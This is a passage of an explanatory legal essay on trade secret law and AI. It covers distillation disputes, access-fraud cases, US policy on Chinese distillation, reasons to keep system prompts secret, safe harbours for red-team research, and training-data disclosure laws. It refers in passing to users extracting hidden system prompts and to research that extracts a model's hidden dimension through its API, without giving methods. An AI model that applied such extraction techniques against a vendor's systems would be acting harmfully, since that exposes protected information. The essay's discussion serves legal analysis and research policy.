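More conventional trade secret disputes between AI companies concern departing employees. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that companies are turning to these lawsuits partly because other intellectual property law gives AI technology little protection. These cases can also be hard to win. In June 2026, a federal judge dismissed xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI for the second time. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she found that asking a new employee about past work isn't the same as encouraging them to steal secrets.

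### Whether distillation is theft

American officials and AI companies often describe distillation by Chinese companies as stealing. Sokhansanj thinks this description is legally wrong. A distiller doesn't break in and copy the weights, and the answers it collects aren't clearly protected by copyright, patents or trade secret law. Distillation is also common. Testifying in his case against OpenAI, Elon Musk acknowledged that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and said that AI companies generally do this to each other.

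Vendors have better arguments about how distillers get access. Their terms often forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, so a distiller who accepted the terms has probably broken a contract. But the vendor would have to prove that the distiller agreed to the terms and that the breach caused the vendor to lose money. Pathway disputed both points in its case, arguing that OpenEvidence never asked unregistered users to accept its terms and that a conversation in which Pathway learned nothing had done no harm. A vendor might also struggle to collect damages from a company in China.

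Breaking a contract isn't usually a crime. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer hadn't exceeded his authorised access under the CFAA when he searched a licence plate database in return for money. He had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. By the same reasoning, a customer who uses an ordinary account to collect training data probably doesn't violate the CFAA.

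A vendor has a stronger case if it closes an account and the customer gets back in under a false name. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld convictions of people who had entered other people's credentials on a public government website to obtain protected records. If Anthropic could prove that Chinese companies switched to new fraudulent accounts after bans, it would have a much stronger case about the use of those accounts than about the use of its models' answers.

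Under this distinction, two companies could collect the same million answers and train equally good models, but only the one that lied to get them might face a hacking charge. Sokhansanj considers this the right result because the law would punish deception without giving vendors a new property right in their models' answers.

### The White House memorandum and sanctions

The US government has treated distillation mainly as a national security problem. In April 2026, the White House issued a memorandum warning of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities. The administration has proposed that AI companies and the government share more information about the accounts involved. The memorandum doesn't make distillation illegal, and the administration hasn't condemned the technique itself. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part"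 of creating open models.

Also in April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions. Sokhansanj doubts that sanctions would do much to stop distillation, though they might punish it. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act already lets the government sanction foreigners for serious trade secret theft. But to use that law against an ordinary distiller, the government would have to call the distiller's conduct trade secret theft. Sokhansanj warns that AI companies could then use the same definition in lawsuits against American competitors.

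The national security argument for restricting distillation doesn't depend on who owns a model's answers. If distillation gave a hostile state dangerous abilities, the government would have a reason to restrict it even if the vendor had lost nothing. Sokhansanj accepts this but wants the government to first measure how much distillation contributes. He observes that DeepSeek built some of China's best models even though Anthropic had attributed far fewer exchanges to it than to Moonshot or MiniMax. Anthropic has since reported a much larger DeepSeek campaign. This weakens his comparison, but the campaign can't explain the quality of models that DeepSeek had already released.

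### A legal reason to hide prompts

OWASP advises against relying on a system prompt staying secret. Developers still have a legal reason to hide it, because a company that makes no effort to keep information secret can't claim it as a trade secret.

The measures don't have to be perfect. Goldman expects that a court will eventually find that a developer "did enough", even though a clever user got past its defences. Even if a company expects determined users to extract its prompt, it therefore has a legal reason to take three inexpensive steps: tell its model not to reveal the prompt, forbid extraction in its terms and limit which employees can read the prompt.

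Trade secret law also affects people who don't intend to copy the product. A company that publishes its prompt, as xAI and Anthropic have done, gives up any trade secret in that text. A company that hopes to sue a competitor therefore has a reason not to publish, even if users would benefit from knowing which rules a medical or financial chatbot follows. The law doesn't require the company to show that secrecy benefits users.

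Courts might still reject a token effort to protect a prompt. If nearly anyone could extract the prompt with one ordinary question, the company would struggle to argue that competitors couldn't readily ascertain it. Agatha Liu, a lawyer who spoke to Bloomberg Law, advises developers to make their systems more resilient instead of relying on the law.

### Terms of use and honest researchers

A contract deters people who have something to lose by breaking it. A university researcher uses a real name, publishes the results and may need the same account for the next project. Someone abroad who distills a model through false accounts has much less to fear from breaking the terms.

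Working with a vendor's approval can limit what researchers make public. In a 2024 study, Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's approval, which let them confirm their results and gave OpenAI time to protect its API. But they agreed to withhold the figures for GPT-3.5, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's confirmation that these were correct. A criminal using the same method wouldn't have asked for permission or told OpenAI about the weakness.

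*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they do safety research in good faith and follow the company's rules for reporting vulnerabilities. Independent reviewers, such as universities, could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't simply exclude its critics.

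Researchers need protection from both legal action and loss of access. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the CFAA, but companies can still sue. The Copyright Office's view of adversarial prompts doesn't prevent them from suing for breach of contract either. Even a researcher who faces no legal threat can lose access halfway through an experiment.

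Extraction research is a difficult case for a safe harbour because researchers may have to reveal a company's secret to prove their result. To show that outsiders can calculate a model's hidden dimension, for example, they may have to publish the number, whereas testing whether a model gives dangerous advice doesn't require publishing the company's secrets. A company could reasonably ask researchers to keep the number private and allow time to fix the weakness. But if it could also veto publication of the method, other vendors might remain exposed to an attack they didn't know about.

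### Laws that require disclosure

Legislators can also require vendors to disclose some of what they keep secret. The EU's AI Act requires a summary of training data, though under its preamble the summary should be broad in scope but not technically detailed, to accommodate trade secrets. This helps explain why OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra could be so vague.

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect at the start of 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, whether the datasets contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. The law has no general exception for trade secrets.

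xAI sued to block it in December 2025, arguing that forced disclosure would destroy the value of its trade secrets without compensation and violate its freedom of speech. The first argument has some support in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), where the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the US Constitution. A government that destroys it may therefore owe compensation. But the Court also found that a pesticide company couldn't object to the disclosure of data it had submitted when the law already allowed that disclosure. A developer that releases a new model in California knowing about AB 2013 is in a similar position. The objection is stronger for older models, because the law reaches back to systems released since 2022.

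The strength of the objection also depends on which details are disclosed. Competitors learn little from hearing that a developer used Common Crawl, since many of them use it too. They could learn more from a list of licensed sources, and much more from the filters and proportions used to combine them. A high-level summary needn't reveal the filters or proportions.

Copyright lawsuits give developers another reason to keep their sources private, but trade secret law isn't meant to protect the value of avoiding a lawsuit.
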